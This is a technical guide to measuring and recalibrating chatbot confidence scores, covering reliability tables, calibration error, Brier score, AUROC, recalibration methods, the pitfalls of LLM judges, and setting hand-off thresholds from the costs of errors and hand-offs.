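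Hayes and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on answers that seven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, gave to 20 sets of test questions. The trained model reads the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it, then outputs one of two tokens for right or wrong. The score is the probability of the "right" token. On 1,953 unseen answers its AUROC was 0.863, and a version a tenth of the size did almost as well. On questions that some models got right and others got wrong, it still ranked the right answers higher, so it had not simply learned to spot hard questions. Removing hedges such as "maybe" from the answers barely changed the result.

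A company should expect the second model to perform worse on customer conversations than on the test questions. The model was also given labels showing which set each test question came from, and its AUROC fell to 0.813 without them. Customer messages have no such labels. The test questions covered subjects such as mathematics and science, whereas a customer may ask about a shop's return period, which the model has no information about unless someone gives it the help page.

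The training data also needs enough wrong answers. When the researchers trained only on answers from four strong models, the average AUROC on answers from 11 unfamiliar models was 0.649. Adding answers from three weaker models raised it to 0.814. A company whose bot rarely makes mistakes would have to collect wrong answers deliberately, perhaps by running older models on the same questions.

Calibration also gets worse on new models. On four open models absent from the training data, the calibration error was between 0.213 and 0.296, although recalibrating on about 100 graded answers brought it below 0.1. The method from Hayes and colleagues also works with closed models because it needs only the text, whereas the classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained needed the model's internal state.

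### How the scores compare

The table shows two of the few experiments that test several of these scores on the same answers. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

| Experiment | Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kang | Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Kim and Kang | Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
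| Kim and Kang | Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Hayes and colleagues | Stated confidence | 0.299 | 0.610 |
| Hayes and colleagues | Verdict of a language model asked to judge the answer | 0.110 | 0.532 |
| Hayes and colleagues | Agreement among five answers from a stand-in model | 0.266 | 0.466 |
| Hayes and colleagues | Separate trained model | 0.107 | 0.863 |

The agreement figure comes from the text-only questions and is unfair to the method, because the repeated answers came from a different model from the one being scored. The two token-probability rows have almost the same calibration error, but the scores were usually too low after the bare question and always too high on average after the original prompt. A manager who saw only the calibration error would not know whether to raise or lower the scores.

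Stated confidence had the highest calibration error in both experiments, but this error is fairly easy to correct. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), recalibration cut it from 0.618 to 0.029 on one set of factual questions. Hayes and colleagues cut it from 0.299 to 0.034 with a simple fitted curve, but the AUROC stayed at 0.610.

Comparing models on calibration error alone is also risky. If two bots state 95% confidence in every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their calibration errors are 0.05 and 0.25, yet neither bot's scores help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for differences in accuracy in several ways, including by comparing models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. After correction, the model that had first looked better calibrated often came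 out worse. A company choosing between vendors can avoid part of the problem by also comparing how well each bot's scores rank its right answers above its wrong ones.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

Language models start out better calibrated than this record suggests. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that if raising or lowering all the model's high probabilities together would improve its predictions, training has not yet reached its optimum, so good pretraining should remove that kind of miscalibration. Training with the same loss function made the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues overconfident, but those classifiers had learned nearly all their training examples, which is much harder with a vast body of text.

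Later training can worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for responses that people prefer or that pass a test. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how people's preferences can harm calibration. People who compare responses often choose a confident, fluent one over a hedged one. The program that learns to imitate their choices then rewards confidence, so the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

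Tests that reward guessing add to the problem. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine graded this way. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to guess. Letting a model search documents does not remove the incentive, because guessing still earns more points on average than "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing useful.

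Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

- p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points,

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and at 0.9 it is 9. A model with an 80% chance of being right would expect to gain 0.2 points by answering under the lower target and to lose a full point under the higher one. One can then check whether it answers and declines at the right times without asking it for a number.

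The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper reports no experiment in which changing the grading made a model less overconfident. A company can still avoid the same mistake by not choosing or tuning its bot only by the share of questions answered correctly, since that favours a bot that guesses over one that hands off when it should. *Act or Escalate?* directly tests whether a model makes good hand-off decisions on its own.

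### Several steps in a row

Many service tasks involve several steps. To refund a double charge, a bot may have to identify the customer, find the two payments, check the policy, choose the amount and issue the refund. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A threshold of 0.95 on every step would therefore let through a process that fails almost one time in four.

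Errors in a real conversation are seldom independent. A bot that finds the wrong payment will probably also choose the wrong amount. If all the errors fell in the same conversations, 95% of refunds would still be entirely right, but only 75% would be if no two errors fell in the same conversation. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that perfectly calibrated steps do not give a calibrated score for the whole task. A company therefore has to grade complete refunds to learn how often they succeed.

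Lin and colleagues also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging the scores over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks.

Calibration also tends to get worse when a conversation goes beyond one question. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports results for three methods of scoring Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Their calibration errors were between 6 and 20 percentage points on the first turn and between 26 and 28 points on the second. A company that checks its scores only on customers' opening messages could easily miss this increase.

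### Choosing a score for a bot

For a bot that answers from help pages, a support check is the most natural starting point because it can compare the answer with the documents the answer depends on. A relevance check is also needed. Retrieval similarity is better for detecting that the search has found nothing than for approving a reply.

A bot that chooses from a fixed set of queues, forms or actions can use the probability of the option token as its confidence score. This adds almost no cost, but the evidence that the score is well calibrated comes mainly from one simulated sales task, so the score still needs testing on real conversations. The company should keep the prompt's wording fixed once it has set the threshold.

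Some providers do not return token probabilities. Stated confidence is then the cheapest choice, provided the company first checks that it ranks answers well enough to be useful and then recalibrates it. Agreement among several attempts may justify its cost for short factual answers in chat or email, but the extra delay makes it a poor choice for phone calls. The system can also ask the model several times whether a draft is true and use the share of "True" answers as the confidence score. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* describes this variant of P(True).

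The company can also run the closed model's drafts through a small open model and read the token probabilities from the open model. Kim and Kang found that models give lower token probabilities to answers written under a different prompt, so the company has to set the checker's threshold using drafts from the bot it will check. A company with thousands of graded conversations can also train the checker to predict correctness. If the company can supply the retrieved help pages too, the checker can learn to detect when a reply departs from them.

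A bot that can change an account needs a confidence score before it makes the change. A wrong lookup does little harm if the bot checks the result, but a score attached to the closing message comes too late to stop a wrong refund. The bot can instead present the proposed refund, with the payment and the amount, as a yes-or-no question to a model that exposes token probabilities, and issue the refund only if the probability of "yes" is above the threshold.

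## Measuring and correcting calibration on your own conversations

Published experiments mostly use test questions, so a company has to measure how often its own bot is right at each confidence score. The company needs a set of its own conversations in which the bot drafted an answer, the system scored it, and someone checked whether the answer was correct.

### Drafting, grading and splitting

The company starts with a random sample of past or live conversations. The bot drafts an answer in each one, but the customer sees only the usual service's reply. No customer gets a wrong answer from the test, and the company can grade drafts that score below the current threshold, which it couldn't do if it used only answers the bot had already sent.

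When a bot is tested on past conversations, it should get only the messages up to the point being tested and, as far as possible, the help pages and account records as they were that day. If the transcript still contains the human agent's reply, the bot can copy it and will seem better than it is. A random sample of conversations keeps topics in their usual proportions. A company that adds extra conversations in a rare language should give them less weight in the overall figures.

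The company then defines "correct" before anyone starts grading. A test with unsent drafts cannot show whether the bot would have solved the problem, because the customer never acted on the answer. Graders can judge whether the draft is true, follows the policy and applies to this customer. To grade "The second charge is only a pending authorisation", they need to see the account. The definition should also cover how to grade partial answers and drafts that only ask a question. Graders can use the human agent's reply as evidence, but it can be wrong.

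Graders should not see the confidence score, which could sway them. Two people should grade some of the same drafts independently. Suppose they both grade 200 drafts and agree on 176 of them, or 88%. One marks 75% of the drafts correct and the other 73%, so they would agree on 61.5% by chance (0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

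The agreement score here is 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 24 disagreements are worth discussing because they often come from a vague definition, which the company can fix before grading the rest.

Grading errors limit how accurately the company can measure calibration. If graders misjudge 5% of drafts at random, a group of drafts that is 99% correct will appear 94% correct. The company would then wrongly conclude that its highest scores are overconfident.

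Finally, the company splits the graded conversations into one part for fitting a correction and another for testing it. The guidance for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, is also to keep the data for training a classifier separate from the data for calibrating it. Conversations used to tune the bot's prompt should likewise be kept out of the calibration data. In their simulated sales task, Liu and Du put each customer in only one part of the data and withheld the correct answers to the test cases until they had chosen every setting. Repeated answers to the same question also belong in the same part.

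### Grading by another language model

Grading thousands of drafts by hand is expensive, so many teams have a language model, called a judge, grade them instead. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chat answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The paper considers this good enough for screening in some settings, but not proof that a judge is reliable in every field. It also lists common biases, their approximate sizes and a remedy for each:

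| Bias | What the judge favours | Size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The answer in a particular place, when comparing two | 5–15% | Randomise the order |
| Verbosity | Longer answers, whatever their quality | 10–20% | Adjust for length |
| Self-preference | Answers from its own model family | 10–25% | Use a different judge |

Position bias matters mainly when the judge compares two drafts. Verbosity bias and self-preference could also affect grades for single drafts. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites evidence that judges respond to an answer's sentiment, so they could favour a warm but wrong reply to an upset customer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

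A lenient judge can make a bot look less overconfident than it is. Suppose a bot's average score is 0.825 and 74% of its drafts are correct. If the judge passes 30% of the wrong drafts and fails 2% of the right ones, it will mark about 80% of all drafts correct. The bot then looks overconfident by about 2 percentage points instead of 8.5. The problem may be worst at high scores, because a judge similar to the bot could make the same confident mistakes.

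People therefore need to grade a random part of the judge's sample. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 drafts, and also 80% of a random 500 of them. If people pass 74% of those 500, the company can subtract 6 points from the judge's overall figure. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of correction to compare confidence scores. In one constructed test, an automatic predictor of correctness with a constant bias made the worse of two scores look better, and adding human labels fixed the comparison.

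The correction removes the bias on average, but it does not always save much human grading. In the same tests, an ideal predictor reduced the random variation in the estimate by about 20% compared with using the human labels alone. An uninformative predictor left it unchanged, and a misleading one increased it by 30%. Correcting the judge's average also does not show which individual drafts it misjudged. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes the related point that calibrating a judge's numerical scores can correct their level but not a poor ranking.

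### The reliability table

Suppose the company has set aside its test conversations and has 2,000 other graded ones. It groups these into ranges of confidence scores, called bins, and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of drafts in that bin that were correct.

| Score range | Mean score | Conversations | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.55 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.05 |
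| 0.6–0.7 | 0.65 | 200 | 116 | 58% | 0.07 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.75 | 300 | 198 | 66% | 0.09 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.85 | 500 | 370 | 74% | 0.11 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.95 | 800 | 696 | 87% | 0.08 |
| All | 0.825 | 2,000 | 1,480 | 74% | |

This is a reliability table, and a plot of the share correct against the mean score is a reliability diagram. For a calibrated bot, the points would lie on the diagonal. Here they all lie below it, so the bot is overconfident at every level.

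The expected calibration error weights each gap by the number of conversations in its bin:

- calibration error = sum over bins of (conversations in the bin / all conversations) × |share correct − mean score|

For this table, it is (200 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.07 + 300 × 0.09 + 500 × 0.11 + 800 × 0.08) / 2,000, or 0.085.

With a raw threshold of 0.8, the bot answers the 1,300 conversations in the top two bins. If the scores were probabilities, 15% of the 500 answers in the lower bin and 5% of the 800 in the higher one would be wrong, for a total of 115 errors, or about 9%. The graders found 130 and 104 wrong answers, a total of 234, or 18%, which is about twice as many as a manager who trusted the scores would expect.

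The calibration error does not show whether a bot is overconfident or underconfident. *When to Call an LLM* (2026) describes a system that recognises emotions in conversation and passes uncertain cases to a language model. On one dataset, the system was right 62.8% of the time with an average confidence of 59.2%, and its calibration error was 0.038. Because it was underconfident, its main problem was passing on cases it had already got right. An overconfident bot with the same calibration error would instead send out too many wrong answers.

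Sometimes the scores are on a different scale. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026), a system that chose among many possible actions gave its choices an average probability of 0.0014 but succeeded 64% of the time. Any threshold in the usual range would have sent every case to a human.

Chance also produces gaps, and because the formula counts every gap as positive, they cannot cancel out between bins. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have an average calibration error of about 0.017 in a sample with these bin sizes. Using more bins would raise that figure, while using fewer could let opposite errors cancel out within a bin. A difference of 0.002 between two bots therefore means very little in a sample of this size, but a calibration error of 0.085 is well above what chance would produce.

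### Other measures and what they hide

The Brier score measures how far each confidence score is from the outcome, which is 1 for a correct draft and 0 for a wrong one:

- Brier score = average of (confidence score − outcome)²

A draft scored 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum averaged in the Brier score if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the Brier score most. If every conversation in the example has the mean score of its bin, the Brier score is 0.184. Scoring every draft 0.74 would give a calibration error of zero but a higher Brier score, 0.192. The bot's Brier score is lower because its scores separate some right answers from wrong ones, which the calibration error does not measure.

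The Brier score combines both properties, so a change in the score may not show which one changed. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* warns that a model with a lower Brier score may be worse calibrated but much better at telling cases apart. The score also depends on how easy the questions are. A bot that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.048, even though those confidences can't rank its answers.

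AUROC measures only how well the scores rank right drafts above wrong ones. The example has 1,480 right drafts and 520 wrong ones, which make 769,600 pairs of one right and one wrong draft. The right draft has the higher score in 68% of these pairs, counting a tie as half, so AUROC is 0.68. AUROC does not show whether the scores are too high or too low. It also gives every pair equal weight, including pairs whose scores are both far below any threshold the company would use.

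The curve of error rate against coverage shows both figures at each threshold, and the next table gives five points on it. The last column is the lowest error rate possible at the same coverage, calculated as if the system accepted all its right answers before any wrong ones (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*).

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate the scores imply | Actual error rate | Error rate with perfect ranking |
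|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 17.5% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 14.4% | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 11.9% | 21.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 8.8% | 18.0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 5.0% | 13.0% | 0% |

Poor calibration causes the gap between implied and actual error rates, while the last two columns differ because of poor ranking. At 65% coverage, a perfect ranking would remove all 234 errors. A real score is unlikely to achieve that, but the comparison shows how much a better score could help.

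Researchers often summarise the accuracy-coverage curve by the area under it. According to Rabanser and Papernot, this area favours models that are already accurate when they answer everything. It also averages over levels of coverage that a company may never use. The curve itself weights all errors equally, so a wrong opening time counts as much as a wrong refund.

It also matters whether a vendor reports the errors in automatic replies as a share of all errors or of the replies sent. Hayes and colleagues describe a help-desk scenario in which their trained score sorts answers into high, medium and low confidence. The high-confidence group contained 35–43% of queries and only 9% of all errors, but its answers were 88–90% accurate, so 10–12% of the replies sent automatically would still have been wrong.

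### Methods of recalibration

The main methods of recalibration differ in how flexible the fitted function is.

**Temperature scaling** divides all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax:

- score of an intent = exp(its logit / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over all intents

In the earlier example with logits of 3, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the top score from 0.67 to 0.51. A temperature above 1 reduces confidence, and one below 1 increases it. If the system provides only a single score s instead of a list of logits, the company can convert s to log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), and divide z by T.

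**Platt scaling** adds a second number, so it can shift the scores as well as stretch or squeeze them:

- recalibrated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Both methods are usually fitted by minimising log loss on the graded conversations. For the 2,000 conversations, this gives a temperature of about 1.6, and about a = 0.68 and b = −0.12 for Platt scaling. A raw score of 0.85 has log-odds of 1.73. Platt scaling turns this into 0.68 × 1.73 − 0.12 = 1.06, which corresponds to a score of 0.74.

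| Mean raw score | Share correct | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 66% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 74% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 87% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Calibration error | | 0.010 | 0.004 |

These errors are artificially low because the functions were fitted to the same conversations. The company still has to calculate the error on the test conversations.

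**Histogram binning** replaces every score in a bin with the bin's share of correct answers. If 74% of the answers in a bin were correct, scores of 0.81 and 0.89 in that bin would both become 0.74. The method can fit any pattern of miscalibration, but each bin needs enough graded conversations.

**Isotonic regression** also produces steps, but it chooses their boundaries from the data and never lets the function fall as the raw score rises. If a higher-scoring group has a lower share of correct answers than the group below it, the method merges them. For example, if the 0.65 bin had been only 48% correct, isotonic regression would merge it with the 0.55 bin and give both a score of 0.49. Because the method is flexible, it can easily fit chance patterns in a small sample, and a common rule of thumb is to avoid it with far fewer than 1,000 graded cases.

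Guo and colleagues compared three of these methods on their image and text classifiers. The calibration errors are in percentage points.

| Test | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in 100 categories, 110-layer network | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| News articles in 20 categories | 8.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Film reviews, two labels | 6.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
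| Film reviews, five labels | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Reuters articles in 8 categories | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Temperature scaling did best on the images, but no method was consistently best on text. Fitting more parameters could make calibration much worse. A version of Platt scaling that mixed all the logits raised the calibration error on images in 100 categories from 16.5 to 25.5 points, because it had thousands of parameters to fit. A company with 150 intents could easily make the same mistake.

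Recalibration also helps little when scores are already well calibrated, as with the Reuters articles. In Liu and Du's sales assistant, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.032 to 0.016 for decisions about involving a manager, but the error rose from 0.016 to 0.018 for decisions about committing to a price. With 1,512 test decisions, that increase could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to recalibrate the price scores.

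The choice of method should depend on the shape of the miscalibration and the number of graded conversations. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that some classifiers push probabilities towards 0 and 1, and examined which distortions Platt scaling and isotonic regression can correct. For a first attempt with a few hundred graded conversations, temperature or Platt scaling is the safer choice. Binning and isotonic regression become more attractive when the company has thousands and a simple curve cannot fit the reliability diagram.

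The number of wrong answers in the sample matters as well as the sample's total size. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss from estimating binned scores with finite data. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples in the rarer class, so halving it takes four times as many of those examples. If a bot is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 graded conversations contain only about 50 wrong answers.

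A company may have no graded conversations of the kind it needs, for example before it opens the bot to a new group of customers. Dey and colleagues trained a separate predictor of correctness on graded questions, ran it on ungraded questions of a new kind, and fitted an isotonic function to its predictions. Across six such changes, the average squared error was 4.9–16.4% lower than with an isotonic function fitted to the old grades. But a predictor that is consistently too optimistic will make the recalibrated scores too high, so the company still needs some graded conversations from the new group to check the result.

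### A new scale needs a new threshold

A company that recalibrates its scores has to convert its threshold too. In the worked example, Platt scaling turns a raw score of 0.80 into about 0.69 and a raw score of 0.90 into about 0.80. If the manager leaves the threshold at 0.8, the bot answers 800 conversations instead of 1,300. The error rate falls from 18% to 13%, but only because the bot hands off more conversations.

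The effect can be much larger when many answers share the same score. In one of Dey and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, the threshold for accepting an answer without review was 0.9. Adapting the scores to harder problems lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73.0% to zero. Dey and colleagues conclude that lower prediction error does not necessarily lead to better decisions about what to review.

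### Why recalibration does not improve ranking

A recalibration function that keeps the drafts in the same order cannot change AUROC, and each raw threshold has an equivalent on the new scale that accepts the same drafts. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.69 on the recalibrated scores accepts the same 1,300 drafts as 0.80 did on the raw scores, including the same 234 wrong answers. Recalibration raises the error rate implied by the scores from 9% to 18%, which is the actual rate for these drafts.

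Perfectly calibrating the score in every bin would lower the Brier score in the example only from 0.184 to about 0.176, because gaps between scores and observed accuracy account for only about 0.008 of it. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that, in general, recalibration can reduce the error from poor calibration but cannot recover information that the original score left out.

Binning and isotonic regression are small exceptions because they create ties, so the company can no longer choose between drafts scored 0.81 and 0.89. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for systems that withhold answers. Temperature scaling is another small exception because it can change the order when a classifier has more than two intents. Two messages with top scores of 0.622 and 0.624 might get 0.56 and 0.48 at a temperature of 2, if the first has one close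 rival intent and the second has two more distant ones. In Rabanser and Papernot's image tests, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the gap from perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed that gap the most.

To rank drafts better, the system needs information that the original score lacks, such as a check against the help pages or a trained predictor of correctness. Dey and colleagues tested four language models on yes-or-no reading questions. A predictor that used the models' internal states had a Brier score 0.012 to 0.017 lower than an order-preserving correction of the original score fitted to that predictor, so the correction lost some of the useful information in the predictor.

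### Opposite errors in two languages

A score can be well calibrated overall and wrong for every group of customers. After Platt scaling, the 500 conversations in the 0.8–0.9 bin score about 0.74, and 74% of the drafts are correct. Suppose 300 of the conversations were in English and 200 in Spanish.

| Language | Conversations | Correct | Share correct | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
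| English | 300 | 252 | 84% | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 200 | 118 | 59% | 0.74 |
| Both | 500 | 370 | 74% | 0.74 |

The score is 10 points too low for English and 15 points too high for Spanish. These errors cancel out, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error. With a threshold of 0.7, the bot answers all 500 customers, and 41% of the Spanish speakers get a wrong answer. Errors can also cancel out between two topics, such as deliveries and refunds.

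In a starker example from Dey and colleagues, every answer has a score of 0.8 and 80% are right, but all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, even though anyone who knew which questions required that conversion could predict every failure. Their experiments also show that scores can improve on average but get worse for one group. When they adapted one model's scores to harder mathematics problems, the squared error fell by about 0.006 overall but rose by about 0.005 for basic algebra.

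A company can look for such errors by making a separate reliability table for each main language, topic and channel, and for early and late turns. With many small groups, some will look badly calibrated by chance, so it is better to choose the important groups in advance and confirm any large gap on new conversations. Errors can still go unnoticed in unchecked groups. In a controlled test by Dey and colleagues, a check that used each answer's subgroup detected cancelling errors that a check based only on the score could not.

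If a group has enough graded conversations, the company can fit a separate correction for it. In the example, English drafts in this bin would then get 0.84 and Spanish drafts 0.59. This does change the order, because language adds information that the original score did not use. With a threshold of 0.7, the bot would answer the 300 English speakers with an error rate of 16% and hand off the 200 Spanish speakers. It would avoid 82 wrong answers, but 118 Spanish speakers would wait for a person even though the bot's draft was correct.

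## Setting the threshold from the costs of errors and hand-offs

With calibrated scores, a company can predict how many wrong answers each threshold will let through, but how many it should accept depends on what a wrong answer costs compared with a hand-off. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", because it has to change when the stakes change.

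### Comparing two expected costs

Suppose the bot's draft has a probability p of being right. A right answer costs the company nothing, a wrong answer costs E, and a hand-off costs H. Sending the draft then costs (1 − p) × E on average, so the bot should send it when

- (1 − p) × E < H

Dividing both sides by E and rearranging gives the threshold:

- answer if p > 1 − H/E

If an error costs $40 and a hand-off costs $6, the threshold is 0.85. Sending a draft with a 90% chance of being right costs $4 on average, which is less than the hand-off, but at 80% the average rises to $8. If a hand-off costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and the bot should answer everything.

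Engineers know this as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an image. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection that costs 0.2 times as much as an error, so the system answers only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. The difference between 0.88 and 0.96 doesn't matter, since the system would answer in both cases. A company's scores therefore have to be most accurate around the threshold.

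Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the more general principle that the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if it is wrong in most cases. A bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a bot can rationally hand off a conversation when its draft is probably right.

The rule requires calibrated scores. *Act or Escalate?* proves that with perfect calibration the rule's threshold has a lower expected cost than any other, and that a larger constant bias in the scores adds more cost. If every score is 0.11 too high, a threshold of 0.85 lets through drafts with only a 74% chance of being right.

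A company can also use the formula backwards to find the cost ratio that its current threshold implies. A threshold t is right only if an error costs 1/(1 − t) times as much as a hand-off.

| Threshold | Cost of an error, as a multiple of the cost of a hand-off |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The first row is Dialogflow's default threshold of 0.3. Few managers would say that misinforming a customer is only 1.4 times as bad as transferring one. The default may still work reasonably well, because an intent with a raw score of 0.3 can have much more than a 30% chance of being right. But a manager who recalibrates the scores and keeps the threshold at 0.3 is, in effect, choosing the 1.4 ratio.

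### Allowing for mistakes by human agents

So far, the rule assumes that every hand-off ends in a right answer. Suppose human agents are right with probability q, and their errors cost the same as the bot's. A hand-off then costs H for the transfer and the agent's time, plus (1 − q) × E for the mistakes. The bot should answer when

- (1 − p) × E < H + (1 − q) × E

which simplifies to

- answer if p > q − H/E

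Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when consulting the human is free, the system should defer whenever the human is at least as likely as the system to be right. The confidence threshold is then q, the human's probability of being right, and a cost for each hand-off lowers it.

The next table uses invented figures, with human agents who are right 95% of the time and a hand-off that costs $6.

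| Topic | Cost of an error | Threshold if human agents are always right | Threshold if they are right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | $10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Return deadline | $40 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Cancelling insurance cover | $500 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The threshold never exceeds q, the human agents' accuracy, however expensive errors become. If q is 0.95 and an error about insurance costs $1 million, the threshold is still just under 0.95. A manager who assumed that human agents were always right would set it at almost 1 and send nearly every customer to agents who are wrong 5% of the time.

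Human accuracy also changes the cost ratio that an existing threshold implies. If human agents are right 95% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 implies that an error costs 20 times as much as a hand-off, instead of the 10 times it would imply if agents were always right. No error cost can justify a threshold of 0.97, because that is higher than the agents' own accuracy.

The formula needs adjusting if human errors cost less than the bot's, perhaps because a person notices the customer's confusion and corrects the mistake immediately. If a human error costs $20 and a bot error costs $40, a hand-off costs $7 in total and the threshold is 0.825. If the bot's vendor charges for each answer, the company should subtract that fee from H, because a hand-off avoids it.

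To estimate q, the company has to grade human replies by the same standard as the bot's drafts. An average over all conversations will probably be too high, because the bot tends to hand off the harder ones. Grading human replies to conversations with scores near the threshold gives a more useful figure.

### What uncalibrated scores cost

With an error cost of $40, the correct threshold is 0.80, but a manager who applies it to the raw scores is using the wrong scale. Of the 2,000 graded conversations in the reliability table, 500 have drafts that pass this threshold on raw scores. Those drafts have a mean score of 0.85, but only 74% of them are right.

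- Answering these 500 customers produces 130 errors, which cost $5,200.
- Handing them off costs $3,000 for the transfers and $1,000 for the 25 errors that human agents make, or $4,000 in total.

Trusting the raw scores therefore wastes $1,200. On the recalibrated scale, these drafts score about 0.74 and the same threshold sends them to people.

A company can also find the best threshold for raw confidence scores, without recalibrating them, by adding up the costs at each possible threshold and choosing the one with the lowest total. Elkan recommends this for classifiers that rank cases well but give poor probabilities, and scikit-learn includes a tool that searches for the best threshold given a set of gains and costs. The table below shows the results for the three error costs.

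| Raw threshold | Total if an error costs $10 | Total if an error costs $40 | Total if an error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (bot answers all) | **$5,200** | $20,800 | $260,000 |
| 0.6 | $5,500 | $18,400 | $216,200 |
| 0.7 | $5,960 | $16,640 | $180,400 |
| 0.8 | $6,890 | $14,960 | $138,700 |
| 0.9 | $8,840 | **$13,760** | $89,200 |
| Everything handed off | $13,000 | $16,000 | **$62,000** |

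If a wrong answer costs $10, the bot should answer every customer, even though 26% of its answers are wrong. If a wrong answer costs $500, the bot should hand every customer to a human, because the threshold is 94% and even its best group of drafts is right only 87% of the time.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Searching for the threshold with the lowest total cost partly avoids this problem, but the company should still check the result on its test conversations.

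### Estimating the cost of an error

The cost of an error is the extra cost of a wrong answer compared with a right one. For a wrong answer about a return deadline, a company might arrive at $40 like this:

| Consequence | Chance after a wrong answer | Cost if it happens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer contacts the company again | 70% | $10 | $7 |
| The company pays a refund or a goodwill credit | 20% | $40 | $8 |
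| The customer stops buying | 5% | $400 | $20 |
| A formal complaint or legal claim | 0.5% | $1,000 | $5 |
| Total | | | $40 |

The company can estimate the first two rows from its own records by following up a sample of wrong answers. Lost customers are harder to estimate. People who got a wrong answer may buy less afterwards, but perhaps only because their problem was more serious. Comparing them with customers who had the same kind of problem and got a right answer reduces this bias. Legal claims may be so rare that the records contain none, in which case someone from the legal department should use their judgement to estimate the figure.

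A cost table can easily count the same money twice. Elkan's example is a widely used set of German loan data. The table that came with it lists a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted. But the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases, since it lends nothing. The 1 is a missed profit, measured from a different baseline than the other costs.

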